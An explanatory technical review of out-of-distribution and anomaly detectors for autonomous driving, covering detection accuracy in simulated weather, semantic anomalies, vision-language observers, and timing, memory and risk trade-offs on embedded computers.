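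α = −ln q(g),

where g is the alteration the program actually made and q(g) is the probability the network gave it. If the network gives the right answer 90%, the score is 0.11. If it gives the right answer 20%, the score is 1.61. The network has learned how normal traffic looks when reversed or shuffled, and it should guess worse when the motion is unfamiliar.

A frozen camera has to produce a high score because sixteen copies of one image look the same at double speed, shuffled or backwards. The network therefore gives the same five probabilities whichever alteration is applied, and the score averaged over the five alterations can't be lower than ln 5, or about 1.61.

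A stuck camera is easy to detect without a neural network. A program could subtract each frame from the previous one and raise an alarm if nothing changes while the speedometer shows the car moving. CODiT doesn't use the speedometer, so its score may also rise when the car is waiting at an empty junction, which produces almost the same clip as a frozen camera. The replay test is good evidence that frame-by-frame detectors can miss this fault, but the simple check might catch it as well as CODiT does.

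Detecting skids is a better reason to use a learned detector. Kaur and colleagues tested CODiT on real video, using 72 clips of cars driving straight (24 for training, 14 for calibration and 34 for testing) and 100 clips of cars drifting. With five p-values per window instead of 20, CODiT reached an AUROC of 0.91 when the network had to distinguish all five alterations, and between 0.85 and 0.88 when it had to distinguish only three. Because every familiar clip shows straight driving, the detector might also flag ordinary bends as unfamiliar. The test included no ordinary bends, so it can't show whether this happens.

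### Detecting unusual motion with optical flow

Feng, Ng and Easwaran (2021), in *Improving Variational Autoencoder based Out-of-Distribution Detection for Embedded Real-time Applications*, remove most of the scene's appearance before the encoder receives it. They use optical flow, an estimate of how far and in which direction each part of the picture has moved since the last frame. The calculation assumes that a small patch keeps its brightness as it moves:

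I(x + v, t + 1) = I(x, t),

where I is the brightness at position x and time t, and v is the unknown movement. Colour drops out and distant buildings hardly move, so what remains is mostly the nearby road surface and the objects on it.

The program computes six flow fields from seven consecutive frames. At 25 frames per second, these cover 240 milliseconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 3.3 metres. A VAE with two encoders compresses the horizontal and vertical motion separately, into 12 latent variables each. The score is the sum of all 24 variables' divergences from the standard normal distribution.

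The team trained the network on 27,519 images from Synthia, a collection of simulated driving videos made without CARLA. The test included 60 short episodes of hazardous motion, in which a car or pedestrian suddenly appeared in the lane, vehicles crashed ahead, the gap to the next vehicle suddenly shrank, the car shook up and down, or the car turned at a junction. Across these episodes and two kinds of simulated rain, AUROC ranged from 0.980 to 0.992. The team's own versions of the VAE and β-VAE detectors reached 0.79 and 0.81 at best.

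When Feng and colleagues set the threshold to catch 95% of the hazardous motion, slightly more than half of the alarms were false. To reduce false alarms, they replaced the standard normal distribution, which served as the reference for ordinary motion, with a much narrower bell curve, because flow values in the training images lie close to zero. They also replaced the divergence with the Wasserstein distance, which stays stable when the curve is narrow. Together the two changes raised precision from 0.48 to 0.83. In a version trained on real street video, lengthening the window from one flow field to six raised precision on the same hazards from 0.37 to 0.79.

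Including turns at junctions makes the results harder to interpret. The training scenes contain only straight driving and stops, so a turn is OOD by definition and an alarm counts as correct, even though a passenger would consider an alarm at every corner a mistake.

Feng and Easwaran (2021), in *WiP Abstract*, tested a simpler version that uses a martingale to combine the scores. They used 300 simulated episodes of 60 frames each, some with rain and others with crashes, tailgating and similar hazards.

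| Detector | Unfamiliar episodes detected | Familiar episodes with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| VAE | 88.4% | 68.5% |
| β-VAE | 95.8% | 38.7% |
| Optical flow | 95.8% | 6.3% |

The optical-flow detector is clearly the best of the three. But if the episodes ran at 25 frames per second, each lasted 2.4 seconds, and a false alarm in 6.3% of them is about 95 an hour. Feng and Easwaran searched for the best threshold for each detector and do not mention using separate episodes for the search, so all three detectors may look somewhat better in the table than they are.

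### The same detectors in rain, fog, snow and darkness

Weather tests allow a comparison with the earlier detectors, though detecting weather doesn't require a detector that uses motion. Kaur and colleagues used Automold, a program that edits finished road images, to add gradually increasing rain, fog, snow or darkness to the 27 clear CARLA drives. In the table, the first number is AUROC and the second is the share of unfamiliar windows that raised an alarm. The threshold allowed false alarms on a fixed share of familiar windows, which the paper gives as 10% in one place and 5% in another.

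| Condition | VAE | β-VAE | Optical flow | CODiT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0.536 / 0% | 0.921 / 81.0% | 0.842 / 27.6% | 0.997 / 98.6% |
| Fog | 0.520 / 2.3% | 0.410 / 2.8% | 0.861 / 28.0% | 0.997 / 98.1% |
| Snow | 0.532 / 0% | 0.975 / 99.7% | 0.959 / 78.2% | 0.967 / 86.5% |
| Night | 0.509 / 1.8% | 0.956 / 71.9% | 0.751 / 0.4% | 0.989 / 94.6% |

The most surprising result is in the first column, where Cai and Koutsoukos's VAE method is barely better than guessing, although it missed none of their own 92 rainy drives. Those drives all showed an approach to a stopped car. Kaur and colleagues used a wider range of drives, and differences between streets may change the reconstruction error more than rain does. Feng and colleagues' versions of the VAE and β-VAE detectors also did poorly, both scoring below 0.5 on Synthia images with rain drawn over them. The evidence that latent-space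 detectors work in simulated rain is therefore weaker than the braking experiment alone suggests.

The β-VAE scored foggy windows as more normal than clear ones, as expected when a change removes detail. But it handled night well, so not every loss of detail causes this failure. The weak result for optical flow in fog is partly intentional. Feng and colleagues chose optical flow because fog hardly affects it, which helps the system detect a car cutting in through the fog but not the fog itself.

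For poor visibility, they propose a separate score that multiplies the VAE's reconstruction error by a factor based on image entropy, a measure of how much detail an image contains. Images with less detail than the training images should get a higher score. (The printed formula takes the minimum of 1 and the entropy ratio, which would leave the scores of those images unchanged, so they probably meant the maximum.) The entropy factor raised precision from 0.54 to 0.71 on darkened Synthia images and from 0.63 to 0.79 on real street images with added fog. It didn't help with fog on Synthia, perhaps because those images were very bright.

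CODiT has the best results overall, but its average delay of zero windows in the foggy drives looks too good. It means that CODiT flagged the first foggy window in every drive, even though the fog is supposed to thicken gradually and that window should look almost clear. Either the team counted the fog as starting only once it was visible, or CODiT was reacting to something else that Automold does to the images. For instance, if Automold draws new raindrops or snowflakes in every frame, they would flicker at random instead of falling, and a network trained on the order of frames would have trouble with that. Fog and rain rendered by CARLA itself would be a better test.

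The optical-flow detector's performance in rain also depends heavily on the images. Feng and colleagues measured an AUROC of at least 0.98 on Synthia but only 0.83 on real street images with added rain, close to the 0.84 that Kaur and colleagues found. On those street images, their version of the VAE detector scored slightly higher, at 0.87.

### New objects on the road

Taha, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) observe in *Detecting What Matters* that a car doesn't need to know what an object is to avoid hitting it. An ordinary object detector sorts objects into classes such as car or pedestrian, and it may ignore a hay bale or misclassify it. Their detector has only two classes, harmful and harmless.

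An object counts as harmful if enough of its base lies inside a danger zone in front of the car. The zone is about as wide as a lane, turns with the steering angle and has a length of

depth = 2 × speed + minimum safe distance,

with speed in metres per second. At 5 m/s it reaches 10 metres beyond the minimum distance. The program uses the zone to label the training data but doesn't give it to the network. The network receives a front camera image, a lidar scan, the speed and the steering angle, and has to learn the rule from the labels. Its core is BEVFusion, an existing model that merges camera and lidar data into a view from above.

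The team recorded about 43,000 samples in several CARLA towns and weather conditions. For the test, they recorded 6,351 more and added 11 objects absent from the training data, including a hay bale, a barrel, a shopping bag, a mailbox and several kinds of box and container. Across the test samples, these objects appear 1,043 times as harmful and 16,268 times as harmless.

Taha and colleagues measure success by mean average precision (mAP), which summarises precision at every level of recall and equals 1 for a perfect detector. For familiar objects, mAP was 0.795 for the harmful class and 0.829 for the harmless class. For unfamiliar objects, the score depends on how to count boxes that the network draws where there is no labelled object. If all of these boxes count as errors about unfamiliar objects, mAP is 0.652 for harmful objects and 0.345 for harmless ones. If none do, it is 0.714 and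 0.725. The most common confusion was calling an object harmful one or two frames before it entered the zone, which is fairly benign because each frame lasts only 0.3 seconds.

The network can therefore locate many objects it has never encountered and place them correctly relative to the car's path. But mAP doesn't show how many of the 1,043 dangerous appearances the network missed, which matters most for safety. The new objects may also be less unfamiliar than the list suggests, because the training data already contained many static props from the same simulator, and different boxes look similar in lidar scans.

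The label "harmful" depends only on an object's position relative to the zone. A shopping bag or a steel barrel in the lane counts as harmful, but a child about to run into the road from the pavement counts as harmless until the zone reaches the child. Taha and colleagues describe the rule as a simplified first step. It would need changing for fast roads, because braking distance grows with the square of the speed. A car braking at 7 m/s² from 130 km/h needs about 93 metres to stop, but the zone would extend only 72 metres beyond the minimum distance.

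Once a detector has a 3D box for an object, a few lines of code could check whether the box overlaps the zone, so the rule does not need to be learned. It would be useful to compare this network with an ordinary detector trained to draw a box around any object, followed by that check, but Taha and colleagues report no such comparison. Their detector also does not flag anything as unfamiliar, so it can replace an OOD detector only where the object's position is all that matters.

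### Familiar things in the wrong combination

A self-driving car would be making a mistake if it obeyed a stop sign pictured on a billboard. The sign's position isn't the problem, because it is where billboards usually are.

Work on such semantic anomalies began with language models. *Vision Foundation Model Embedding-Based Semantic Anomaly Detection* (Ronecker, Foutter and colleagues, 2025) reports that Elhafsi and colleagues (2023) used a large language model to monitor what a robot perceives and decides, and to flag anything that conflicts with human intuition. Its judgments agreed well with people's in driving and object-handling tasks, but such models can take several seconds to respond. Sinha and colleagues (2024) therefore added a fast detector that runs first. It compares an embedding of the current scene (a numerical description from a pretrained model) with embeddings of earlier,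 uneventful scenes. A slower language model is used only if the difference is large, to reason about what is wrong and suggest how to respond. The fast detector predicted failures better than GPT-4, but it gave one score for the whole scene and couldn't show where the anomaly was.

Ronecker and colleagues make the same comparison for parts of the image. DINOv2, a vision model trained on 142 million images, divides a picture into 256 patches of 14 by 14 pixels and describes each with 384 numbers. The database holds the patches from drives that the car handled safely. A new patch e gets the score

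s(e) = −max (e · e′) / (‖e‖ ‖e′‖),

where the maximum runs over all patches e′ in the database. A patch with an exact match scores −1, and the score rises as the best match gets worse. (The printed formula also takes the maximum over the patches of the new image, which would give every image the score of its most ordinary patch. The paper's heat maps show a separate score for each patch.)

A second version works with objects. It uses two pretrained models, OWLv2 to draw boxes around them and SAM2 to trace their outlines. It then averages the embeddings inside each outline. Both versions can also filter out small flagged areas.

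To set the threshold, the team scores each normal image against the rest of the database and picks a high quantile of the scores. They exclude images from the same drive, because a neighbouring frame would match almost perfectly and make the threshold far too strict. Randomly sampled calibration frames lack this precaution. However, the paper also mentions choosing thresholds "empirically" and shows how results change with the threshold on the test scenes, so the test data may have influenced the final settings.

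Scoring 256 patches per image creates many chances for a false alarm, which helps explain why the filter is useful. If one normal patch in a thousand exceeded the threshold, and patches were independent, 23% of normal images would contain at least one such patch. The real figure would be lower because neighbouring patches are similar.

The test images come from the CARLA scenes used by Elhafsi, Sinha and their colleagues. They show trucks carrying traffic lights, stop signs on billboards, and out-of-place objects such as a robot or an elephant. The table gives the true positive rate, false positive rate and F1 for the filtered versions and for GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI that received each image with written instructions.

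| Scenes | GPT-4o | Patches | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.33 / 0.03 / 0.47 | 0.36 / 0.36 / 0.36 | 0.44 / 0.17 / 0.51 |
| Traffic lights on trucks | 0.30 / 0.06 / 0.44 | 0.37 / 0.38 / 0.40 | 0.54 / 0.17 / 0.62 |
| Stop signs on billboards | 0.12 / 0.03 / 0.19 | 0.04 / 0.33 / 0.04 | 0.17 / 0.11 / 0.23 |
| Out-of-place objects | 0.62 / 0.08 / 0.71 | 0.57 / 0.33 / 0.56 | 0.37 / 0.18 / 0.45 |

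The object version has the highest overall F1, 0.51, and Ronecker and colleagues call its performance comparable to GPT-4o's, but the comparison depends on how common anomalies are. About one in three test frames contains an anomaly. At the same detection rates, GPT-4o would have the higher F1 if fewer than about three in ten did. On a real road the share would be tiny, and the object version, which flags 17% of normal frames, would be much worse than GPT-4o, which flags 3%.

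However, GPT-4o probably faced an easier test, because it gave only a verdict in words and didn't have to locate the anomaly. For the patch and object versions, the scoring probably required the flagged area to overlap the anomaly, as the paper describes for its localisation measure. The unfiltered patch version flagged 49% of normal frames but was credited with detecting only 36% of anomalous ones, which would be strange if any alarm on an anomalous frame counted. An overlap requirement would also explain how deleting small areas could raise the object version's true positive rate from 0.37 to 0.44.

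Neither approach handles stop signs on billboards well. GPT-4o detected 12% of them, and in one case it described the billboard as a useful safety reminder. It also flagged one truck carrying traffic lights because the truck stood at an odd angle, which counts as a success in the table. This version of GPT-4o dates from November 2024, so its scores are a poor guide to what models available in late 2026 could do with the same images.

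The embedding method's more basic problem is that it flags parts that are missing from the database, and in a semantic anomaly every part is familiar. Some of its successes with trucks came from flagging the truck itself, a Tesla Cybertruck that the database didn't contain. It also raised false alarms on unusual buildings and patches of vegetation. Outlining whole objects helps because the method can then treat the truck and its load as one object, but a billboard with a stop sign on it still looks much like any other billboard. A larger database would reduce the false alarms but wouldn't solve the problem of familiar parts in unusual combinations.

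Some of the errors come from CARLA itself. OWLv2 often draws several overlapping boxes around one simulated street light or traffic sign. SAM2 then cuts the object into fragments, which look anomalous because the database has nothing like them. Ronecker and colleagues suspect that the artificial images may also have caused errors in GPT-4o's output. CARLA's rendering is normal for a small encoder trained only on CARLA images, but both the rendering and the anomaly are unfamiliar to a model pretrained mostly on photographs. A test in the simulator can't easily separate the two effects. A pretrained model might do better on the road, but only a test with real images could establish that.

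### Unusual behaviour between people

Nguyen, Bekit and Yilmaz (2026), in *SENSE-VAD*, built a harder test in which the anomaly lies in how people, animals and vehicles relate to each other. It has 15 kinds of event, including a child running away from a parent, a dog leaving its owner and a police chase on foot. Most of the clips come from three versions of the CARLA simulator. The team also simulated normal counterparts, such as a child walking calmly beside a parent, so that a detector can't succeed just by reacting to the presence of a child.

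Of the 11 video anomaly detectors tested, mostly general methods not designed for driving, the best had an AUROC of 0.57 and the worst 0.37. A detector that predicts the next frame and measures the prediction error scored 0.45, which is understandable, since a child running away from a parent moves much like a child running towards one.

Nguyen and colleagues also questioned Qwen3-VL-4B, a small vision-language model with about four billion parameters, about 220 anomalous and 80 normal frames. When they asked whether anything in the scene was dangerous or unusual, it answered yes for every frame. Across four types of question, it reported an anomaly in 68% of the anomalous frames and 76% of the normal ones. They conclude that the model recognises the people but not the social situation. They may be right, but they showed the model one frame at a time, and it is often impossible to tell from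 a single frame whether a child is running away or a bag has just fallen. A fairer test would use a larger model and show it the whole clip.

The team tried to make the simulated clips look more realistic with NVIDIA's Cosmos Transfer, but found that the tool spoiled the physical interactions on which the anomalies depend.

### A vision-language model as an observer

A vision-language model must also respond in time to be useful in a car. In *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles*, Runwal, Gajare and colleagues (2026) propose running one alongside the main driving system once or twice a second. The model outputs "Normal" or "Anomaly", and an "Anomaly" output transfers control to a fail-safe system. They tested Cosmos-Reason1-7B, NVIDIA's seven-billion-parameter model, on road photographs and scripted hazard clips instead of CARLA scenes.

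Without optimisation, the model took about 25 seconds per frame on an RTX 5090 graphics card. The team reduced this to about half a second by computing attention faster and keeping the model's answers very short. Some versions also used quantization, which stores the model's weights with fewer bits. The results on the video clips show the risk of quantization.

| Weight format | Hazards detected | Normal windows flagged | Time per window |
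|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 (16 bits) | 51 of 66 (77.3%) | 84 of 180 (46.7%) | 0.485 s |
| INT8 (8 bits) | 50 of 66 (75.8%) | 81 of 180 (45.0%) | 0.787 s |
| NF4 (4 bits) | 7 of 66 (10.6%) | 18 of 180 (10.0%) | 0.436 s |

With NF4, recall fell to 10.6%. The model flagged normal windows about as often as hazardous ones, so its answers were almost unrelated to whether a hazard was present. This version still had the highest accuracy of the three, 68.7%, because most windows were normal and it nearly always answered "Normal". On still photographs of damaged roads, NF4 had done slightly better than INT8, so a test on photographs alone would have missed the problem. NF4 was also only 0.05 seconds faster than the 16-bit version. Runwal and colleagues rule out NF4 for video.

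The 16-bit version isn't ready for a car either. It flagged almost half of the normal windows, which would mean about 14 false alarms a minute with a new window every two seconds. Precision was 38% on the video clips and 82.8% on the photographs. Runwal and colleagues consider their goal of at least 80% precision met based on the photographs, but 79% of those showed damaged roads, so a program that labeled every photograph "Anomaly" would have reached 79%. They acknowledge that recall falls short of their 90% goal and advise against using the observer as the only safety layer.

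The half second of computing is only part of the delay. Each window contains five frames taken one second apart, and in the experiment a new window began every two seconds. If a hazard appears just after the last frame of one window, the next window ends two seconds later, and the answer takes another half second. At 50 km/h the car covers about 35 metres in that time. Runwal and colleagues argue that a slow observer is acceptable because semantic anomalies develop over seconds. This is reasonable for a truck carrying traffic lights, which may stay in view for minutes, but less so for a ball rolling into the road.

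## Measurements of computing time, memory and delay

A detector built on a small encoder needs far less computing than a vision-language model, but it still shares the car's computer with the perception network and other programs. It has to fit in memory alongside them and finish processing each image before the next one arrives. Even a detector that meets both requirements may raise its alarm too late for the car to brake.

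### Time per image

Cai and Koutsoukos timed their detectors on a desktop computer with an RTX 2080 graphics card. Ramakrishna and colleagues also used a desktop, but limited each program to about one processor core to imitate the Jetson TX2, a small NVIDIA computer.

| Detector | Hardware | Time per image | Time between images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep SVDD (Cai and Koutsoukos) | Desktop graphics card | 2.2 ms | 50 ms |
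| VAE, 5 copies per image | Desktop graphics card | 18.7 ms | 50 ms |
| VAE, 10 copies | Desktop graphics card | 37.4 ms | 50 ms |
| VAE, 20 copies | Desktop graphics card | 75.2 ms | 50 ms |
| Deep SVDD (Ramakrishna and colleagues) | One processor core | 41 ms | 77 ms |
| VAE, reconstruction error | One processor core | 53 ms | 77 ms |
| β-VAE, 5 latent variables | One processor core | 74 ms | 77 ms |
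| β-VAE, all 30 latent variables | One processor core | About 400 ms | 77 ms |

With 20 copies, the VAE takes 1.5 times as long as the braking system allows, although Cai and Koutsoukos describe their times as much smaller than the time between images. A simulator can pause until the detector has finished, but a camera on a moving car keeps recording. The VAE also takes between 5 and 19 times as long as the distance estimator it monitors, which takes 3.9 ms. Deep SVDD takes only about half as long as the estimator. Each extra VAE copy adds about 3.7 ms, which suggests that the program makes the copies one after another. A graphics card can process several at once, so code that did this would probably be faster.

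The β-VAE with five latent variables finishes with 3 ms to spare. Ramakrishna and colleagues leave the two reasoners' 9 ms out of the total because the reasoners run in parallel with the detector. If everything ran in sequence on one core, it would take 83 ms and miss the next image. The programs had a soft limit of one core and a hard limit of four, and they apparently used the extra cores, which might be busy in a car. Running two Deep SVDD networks took only 2 ms longer than running one, which is hard to explain if both shared a core.

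### Why fewer latent variables save time

One of the networks took 75.4 ms with five latent variables and 379.5 ms with thirty, so each additional variable added about 12 ms. If that rate holds down to zero latent variables, the encoder and the statistical test together take about 15 ms. This part of the running time remains even with fewer latent variables, because the encoder still has to process the whole image.

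Each latent variable adds one divergence to compute, a handful of arithmetic operations that a modern processor can finish in well under a microsecond. Twelve milliseconds therefore suggests an inefficient program, perhaps one that estimates the divergence from random samples or passes each variable to a separate process. With the formula coded directly, all thirty variables should take almost the same time as five. Selecting a few latent variables may still be worthwhile for accuracy, but the fivefold gain in speed is probably due more to the inefficient code than to the method.

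### Memory

Ramakrishna and colleagues measured memory use of 2.49 GB for the β-VAE detector and 0.23 GB for the reasoners. A single Deep SVDD network used 3.2 GB and a chain of two used 6.4 GB. A single reconstruction VAE used 3.6 GB and a chain of two used 7.2 GB. From these measurements, they project that monitoring 38 features would take 136.8 GB with a chain of VAEs, one per feature, and 10.96 GB with one β-VAE.

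*Compressing VAE-Based Out-of-Distribution Detectors for Embedded Deployment* (Bansal, Yuhas and Easwaran, 2024) reports a size of only 67 MB for a β-VAE of the same general design, which is consistent with its roughly 17 million weights of 4 bytes each. Most of the gigabytes in the earlier measurement must therefore be something other than weights, most likely the machine-learning software that each program loads. The exact doubling from one network to two suggests that each network loaded its own copy. Networks in one program could share a copy, so the projection of 136.8 GB is probably far too high. One encoder does need less memory than 38, but the difference is megabytes rather than a hundred gigabytes.

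### From delay to distance

Most of the delay before an alarm comes from waiting for more frames. The β-VAE detector raised its alarm an average of 12.6 frames after the change, which is 0.97 seconds at 13 frames per second. Computing time adds another 0.07 seconds. Deep SVDD took about 11 frames and the reconstruction VAE about 13, so the choice of detector made little difference to the delay.

At the experiment's speed of 0.5 metres per second, the car covers about half a metre in 0.97 seconds. At 97 km/h, the speed at which one of Cai and Koutsoukos's drives began, it would cover 26 metres in the same time. A car that then brakes at 7 m/s² needs another 52 metres to stop.

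This conversion assumes the detector would need the same number of frames at the higher speed, which nobody has tested. At 97 km/h, the 20-frame window covers 41 metres of road instead of 75 centimetres, and the car may pass several buildings and a junction in that distance. The alarm might come before or after 12.6 frames, and the false alarm rate would probably change too.

The delays measured in the braking experiment are more useful because the car was moving at a realistic speed. They averaged 12 to 21 frames at 20 frames per second, or 0.6 to 1.04 seconds. At 97 km/h, a car travels 16 to 28 metres of a 100-metre approach in that time, or slightly less if it has already begun to slow.

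### Trading delay against false alarms

A designer can shorten the delay by lowering the alarm threshold, but this causes more false alarms, as the Deep SVDD results show. The distances are based on an assumed constant speed of 97 km/h.

| Window (frames) | Threshold on log M | Average delay | Distance | False alarms in 108 drives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 | 15.1 frames | 20 m | 2 |
| 5 | 9 | 20.9 frames | 28 m | 1 |
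| 10 | 12 | 14.4 frames | 19 m | 1 |
| 10 | 14 | 17.8 frames | 24 m | 0 |
| 20 | 16 | 12.0 frames | 16 m | 1 |
| 20 | 17 | 13.3 frames | 18 m | 0 |

With a 10-frame window, raising the threshold from 12 to 14 removed the only false alarm and delayed detection by about 5 metres of travel. A difference of one false alarm in 108 drives could easily be due to chance, but the longer delay is expected from how the method works.

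More surprisingly, the longest window gave the shortest delays. The martingale formula may explain this. A 5-frame window reaches a threshold of 9 if all five p-values are about 0.01, whereas a 20-frame window reaches 17 if all twenty are about 0.05. The rain in these drives got heavier gradually, so the long window could respond to a run of slightly odd frames before any very odd ones appeared.

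After a sudden change, the order should reverse. Suppose every old frame in the window has a p-value of 0.5 and every new one has a p-value of 0.0005. The 5-frame window then passes 9 after three new frames, but the 20-frame window passes 17 only after seven, because its other thirteen frames are old. The best window therefore depends on how quickly the hazard appears, and one tuned on gradual rain may react slowly when a car drives out of a tunnel into a storm.

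A faster computer that halved the β-VAE's 74 ms computing time would cut only 37 ms from a delay of about a second. Using the spare time to process more frames per second would shorten the delay more, but more closely spaced frames also make false alarms more likely.

### Tests on small robots

Yuhas, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Embedded Out-of-Distribution Detection on an Autonomous Robot Platform*, put a β-VAE detector on a Duckiebot, a small robot car from Duckietown. The car's Raspberry Pi 3B+, a cheap single-board computer, ran both the detector and a simple lane-following program. The robot drove towards an obstacle 70 cm away and was supposed to stop when the detector scored an image above the threshold. The detector judged each image separately, without a martingale, so nearly all of the delay came from computing.

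The robot hit the obstacle in 5 of 40 runs. In all five, at least one image taken before the collision scored high enough, but the detector finished calculating that score only after the impact. The median calculation took 542 ms (printed as "542sec" in the paper), and the slowest before a collision took 1.33 seconds. The camera delivered 30 images per second, so the detector skipped about 15 of every 16.

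Skipping frames can nearly double the delay. If an obstacle appears just after the camera takes an image, the robot has to wait for the detector to finish processing that image and then a new one. In the worst of the five collisions, the last two calculations took 1.20 and 1.33 seconds. The collisions happened when calculation times were at the slow end of their range, which an average would have hidden. Yuhas and colleagues partly blame the operating system, a version of Linux that doesn't guarantee when a program will run.

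They also used the recorded scores to calculate the effect of a lower threshold. The robot would have stopped farther from the obstacle on average, but it would also have stopped more often when the obstacle was still too far away to matter. The threshold in the experiment was already low, at the 80th percentile of the scores for familiar images, so about one familiar image in five would have stopped the robot.

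Yuhas and Easwaran (2022), in *Demo Abstract*, later ran an optical-flow detector alongside lane following and an object detector on a Jetson Nano with 2 GB of memory. They used confetti falling in front of the robot to simulate snow. Candidate versions of the detector took 44 to 70 ms on average when they ran alone. With all three programs running, the time from image to result stayed below 800 ms. This was fast enough to stop the slow robot, but 800 ms is more than ten times what the detector took alone. The object detector slowed down even more. Yuhas and Easwaran believe that the three programs filled the memory, so the computer kept moving data to and from much slower storage. Timing a detector on an otherwise idle computer can therefore greatly underestimate how long it will take in a car.

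### Making detectors smaller

To reduce the computing a detector needs, engineers can shrink the image, remove parts of the network or store its numbers less precisely. Yuhas, Ng and Easwaran (2022) varied image size, colour and scaling method in *Design Methodology for Deep Out-of-Distribution Detectors in Real-Time Cyber-Physical Systems*. They cut the response time of a β-VAE detector by 37.5% and that of an optical-flow detector by 51.2%, with AUROC losses of 3.5% and 0.7%. The best β-VAE versions all used greyscale images, so colour was apparently unnecessary for detecting the rain and brightness changes in the test. Splitting the detector into several programs that pass results to each other, a common practice in robotics, made it slower.

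Bansal and colleagues stored the β-VAE's weights as 8-bit integers, which reduced the model from 67 to 18 MB. It then took 56 to 90 ms per image on the Jetson Nano, depending on the conversion method. They also removed layers, which shrank the model to 1.6 MB but made it less accurate. Their procedure needs some OOD images to check the remaining accuracy, so it can't show whether a smaller detector still responds to conditions the designers didn't anticipate.

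The half-size encoder by Rahiminasab and colleagues reduced computing time on a Jetson Nano from 132 to 54 ms and model size from 12.4 to 4.4 MB, but it was less accurate on rain and background. They ran it on the CPU because another network might occupy the GPU in a real vehicle.

Measurements on more powerful on-board computers are scarce. In *Towards Real-Time PixOOD*, de Martino, Aromolo and colleagues (2026) say they know of no earlier systematic study of speed and energy use for pixel-level anomaly detection on embedded automotive or railway computers. They tested PixOOD, which compares patch embeddings from a pretrained vision model with typical embeddings for known classes, on a Jetson AGX Orin, a much faster computer in the same family as the Nano. At an image width of 640 pixels, the original program took 235 ms per image, most of it spent on one scoring step that ran on the main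 processor. Moving that step to the graphics chip reduced the total to 62 ms and changed average precision by less than 0.15%. Compiling the whole program for the chip then raised the speed to as many as 75 images per second, or about 13 ms each.

The target was 25 images per second, so the fast version leaves time for other programs. However, its accuracy was measured on road images at the full width of 2,048 pixels, and a small obstacle visible at that width may disappear at 640 pixels.

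New hardware can also change a detector's output, so accuracy measured on a desktop doesn't automatically carry over to the car's computer. On the Orin, one standard routine for the vision model became numerically unstable at 16-bit precision and produced useless results, although it worked on a desktop card. Yuhas, Ng and Easwaran had a similar problem with an accelerator chip that didn't support part of the β-VAE. The obvious replacement prevented the encoder from producing small variances and mixed up the latent variables, so the team had to redesign the output.

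### Designing the detector and the object detector together

If two networks share a processor, a larger detector leaves less time for the object detector it is supposed to protect. Yuhas and Easwaran (2023), in *Co-Design of Out-of-Distribution Detectors for Autonomous Emergency Braking Systems*, try to find the best division between the two. Their car brakes if a small YOLO object detector finds a vehicle or pedestrian, or if the OOD detector raises an alarm. They define risk as the probability of each failure multiplied by its severity, added up over two failures:

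risk = 3 · P(no braking despite a hazard) + 1 · P(braking without a hazard).

Failing to brake gets a severity of 3 because it can cause a head-on collision. Needless braking gets a severity of 1 because another car may hit the self-driving car from behind.

A fault tree traces each failure back to the combinations of events that cause it. Without an OOD detector, the car fails to brake if the object detector misses the hazard or doesn't finish before its deadline. Adding an OOD detector makes this failure less likely, because the car then fails to brake only if the OOD detector also fails to raise an alarm before its own deadline. It also makes needless braking more likely, because any OOD alarm on a frame without a hazard causes the car to brake, even if the frame really is unfamiliar.

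To calculate probabilities from the tree, Yuhas and Easwaran assume that a program that misses its deadline is stopped without triggering the brakes. They also assume that results on successive frames are independent, that the OOD detector's deadline misses don't depend on its output, and that the two networks' outputs are independent of each other when both finish on time. They acknowledge that independence between frames is unrealistic, since the weather rarely changes in a quarter of a second.

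The search varies the image sizes for both networks and the type of OOD detector, either a β-VAE or a reconstruction VAE. It divides the sizes into four regions, tries five random designs in each, and then uses Bayesian optimisation to choose further designs. For every design, it trains both networks, measures their times and tries all alarm thresholds, which requires no retraining. It rejects any design that keeps the processor busier than the best system without an OOD detector. The search found the lowest-risk design within 30 rounds in three-quarters of 100 trials.

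The images came from CARLA's Town 10, and a separate program added rain to them afterwards. The timings came from a Jetson Nano with 2 GB of memory.

| | Object detector only, 4 images/s | Both, 4 images/s | Both, 3 images/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 0.6337 | 0.2104 | 0.2735 |
| Processor in use | 92.5% | 92.3% | 66.5% |
| Image size, object detector | 192 × 192 | 160 × 160 | 384 × 384 |
| Image size, OOD detector | None | 64 × 64 | 16 × 16 |

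Reducing the object detector's image size freed enough processor time to run the OOD detector without increasing the processor's load. Yuhas and Easwaran report a 42.3% reduction in risk, which is the absolute drop from 0.6337 to 0.2104; the relative reduction is 67%. The β-VAE outperformed the reconstruction VAE in every experiment because the reconstruction VAE missed too many deadlines. No design was feasible on the test computer at five images per second.

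### What the risk figure leaves out

The independence assumption removes the main reason for having an OOD detector. Let m be the share of frames on which the object detector misses a hazard, f the share on which it brakes needlessly, h the share that contain a hazard, and a the share on which the OOD detector raises an alarm. If the object detector meets its deadlines, the published formulas reduce to

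risk = 3m(1 − a) + f + a(1 − h − f).

Correct and mistaken OOD alarms both count towards a, and the formula does not account for whether they occur on frames that the object detector gets wrong. A random alarm that went off equally often and took the same computing time would therefore get the same risk. A good OOD detector should do better than a random alarm, because heavy rain both hides pedestrians from the object detector and sets off the OOD alarm.

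For a given object detector, the risk is also linear in a, so it is lowest when alarms are either as rare or as frequent as possible. With invented values of m = 0.2, f = 0.03 and h = 0.8, the risk is 0.63 without an OOD detector. An alarm on every frame would reduce it to 0.20, but the car would never move.

A system that always braked might have had a lower risk than the best design in this experiment, but the comparison doesn't include one. Its risk would be 1 − h, where h is the share of test frames that are hazardous, and that would be lower than the best design's 0.2104 if h were above 79%. A frame counts as hazardous if it contains any vehicle or pedestrian, even one outside the car's path, and such frames are common in a simulated town full of traffic. Eight of the ten rain levels, and so 80% of the images in the dataset, are OOD by the study's definition. Most of the best design's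 remaining risk came from needless braking.

The timing results don't depend on the risk formula. They show that a β-VAE and a small object detector can run together on a very modest computer at four images per second if both use small input images. At 97 km/h, a car travels almost 7 metres between images.

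## Whether an alarm predicts a driving failure

A timely alarm is of little use if the car was not about to fail. Cai and Koutsoukos ran a second CARLA experiment in which an attacker has painted two black lines on the road at a right-hand corner, placed and angled to mislead the car. The car is driven by a network supplied with the simulator and trained on 14 hours of human driving. The network turns camera images directly into steering, throttle and brake commands. In 105 episodes with different lines, the detector raised an alarm every time, but the car crashed in only 69.

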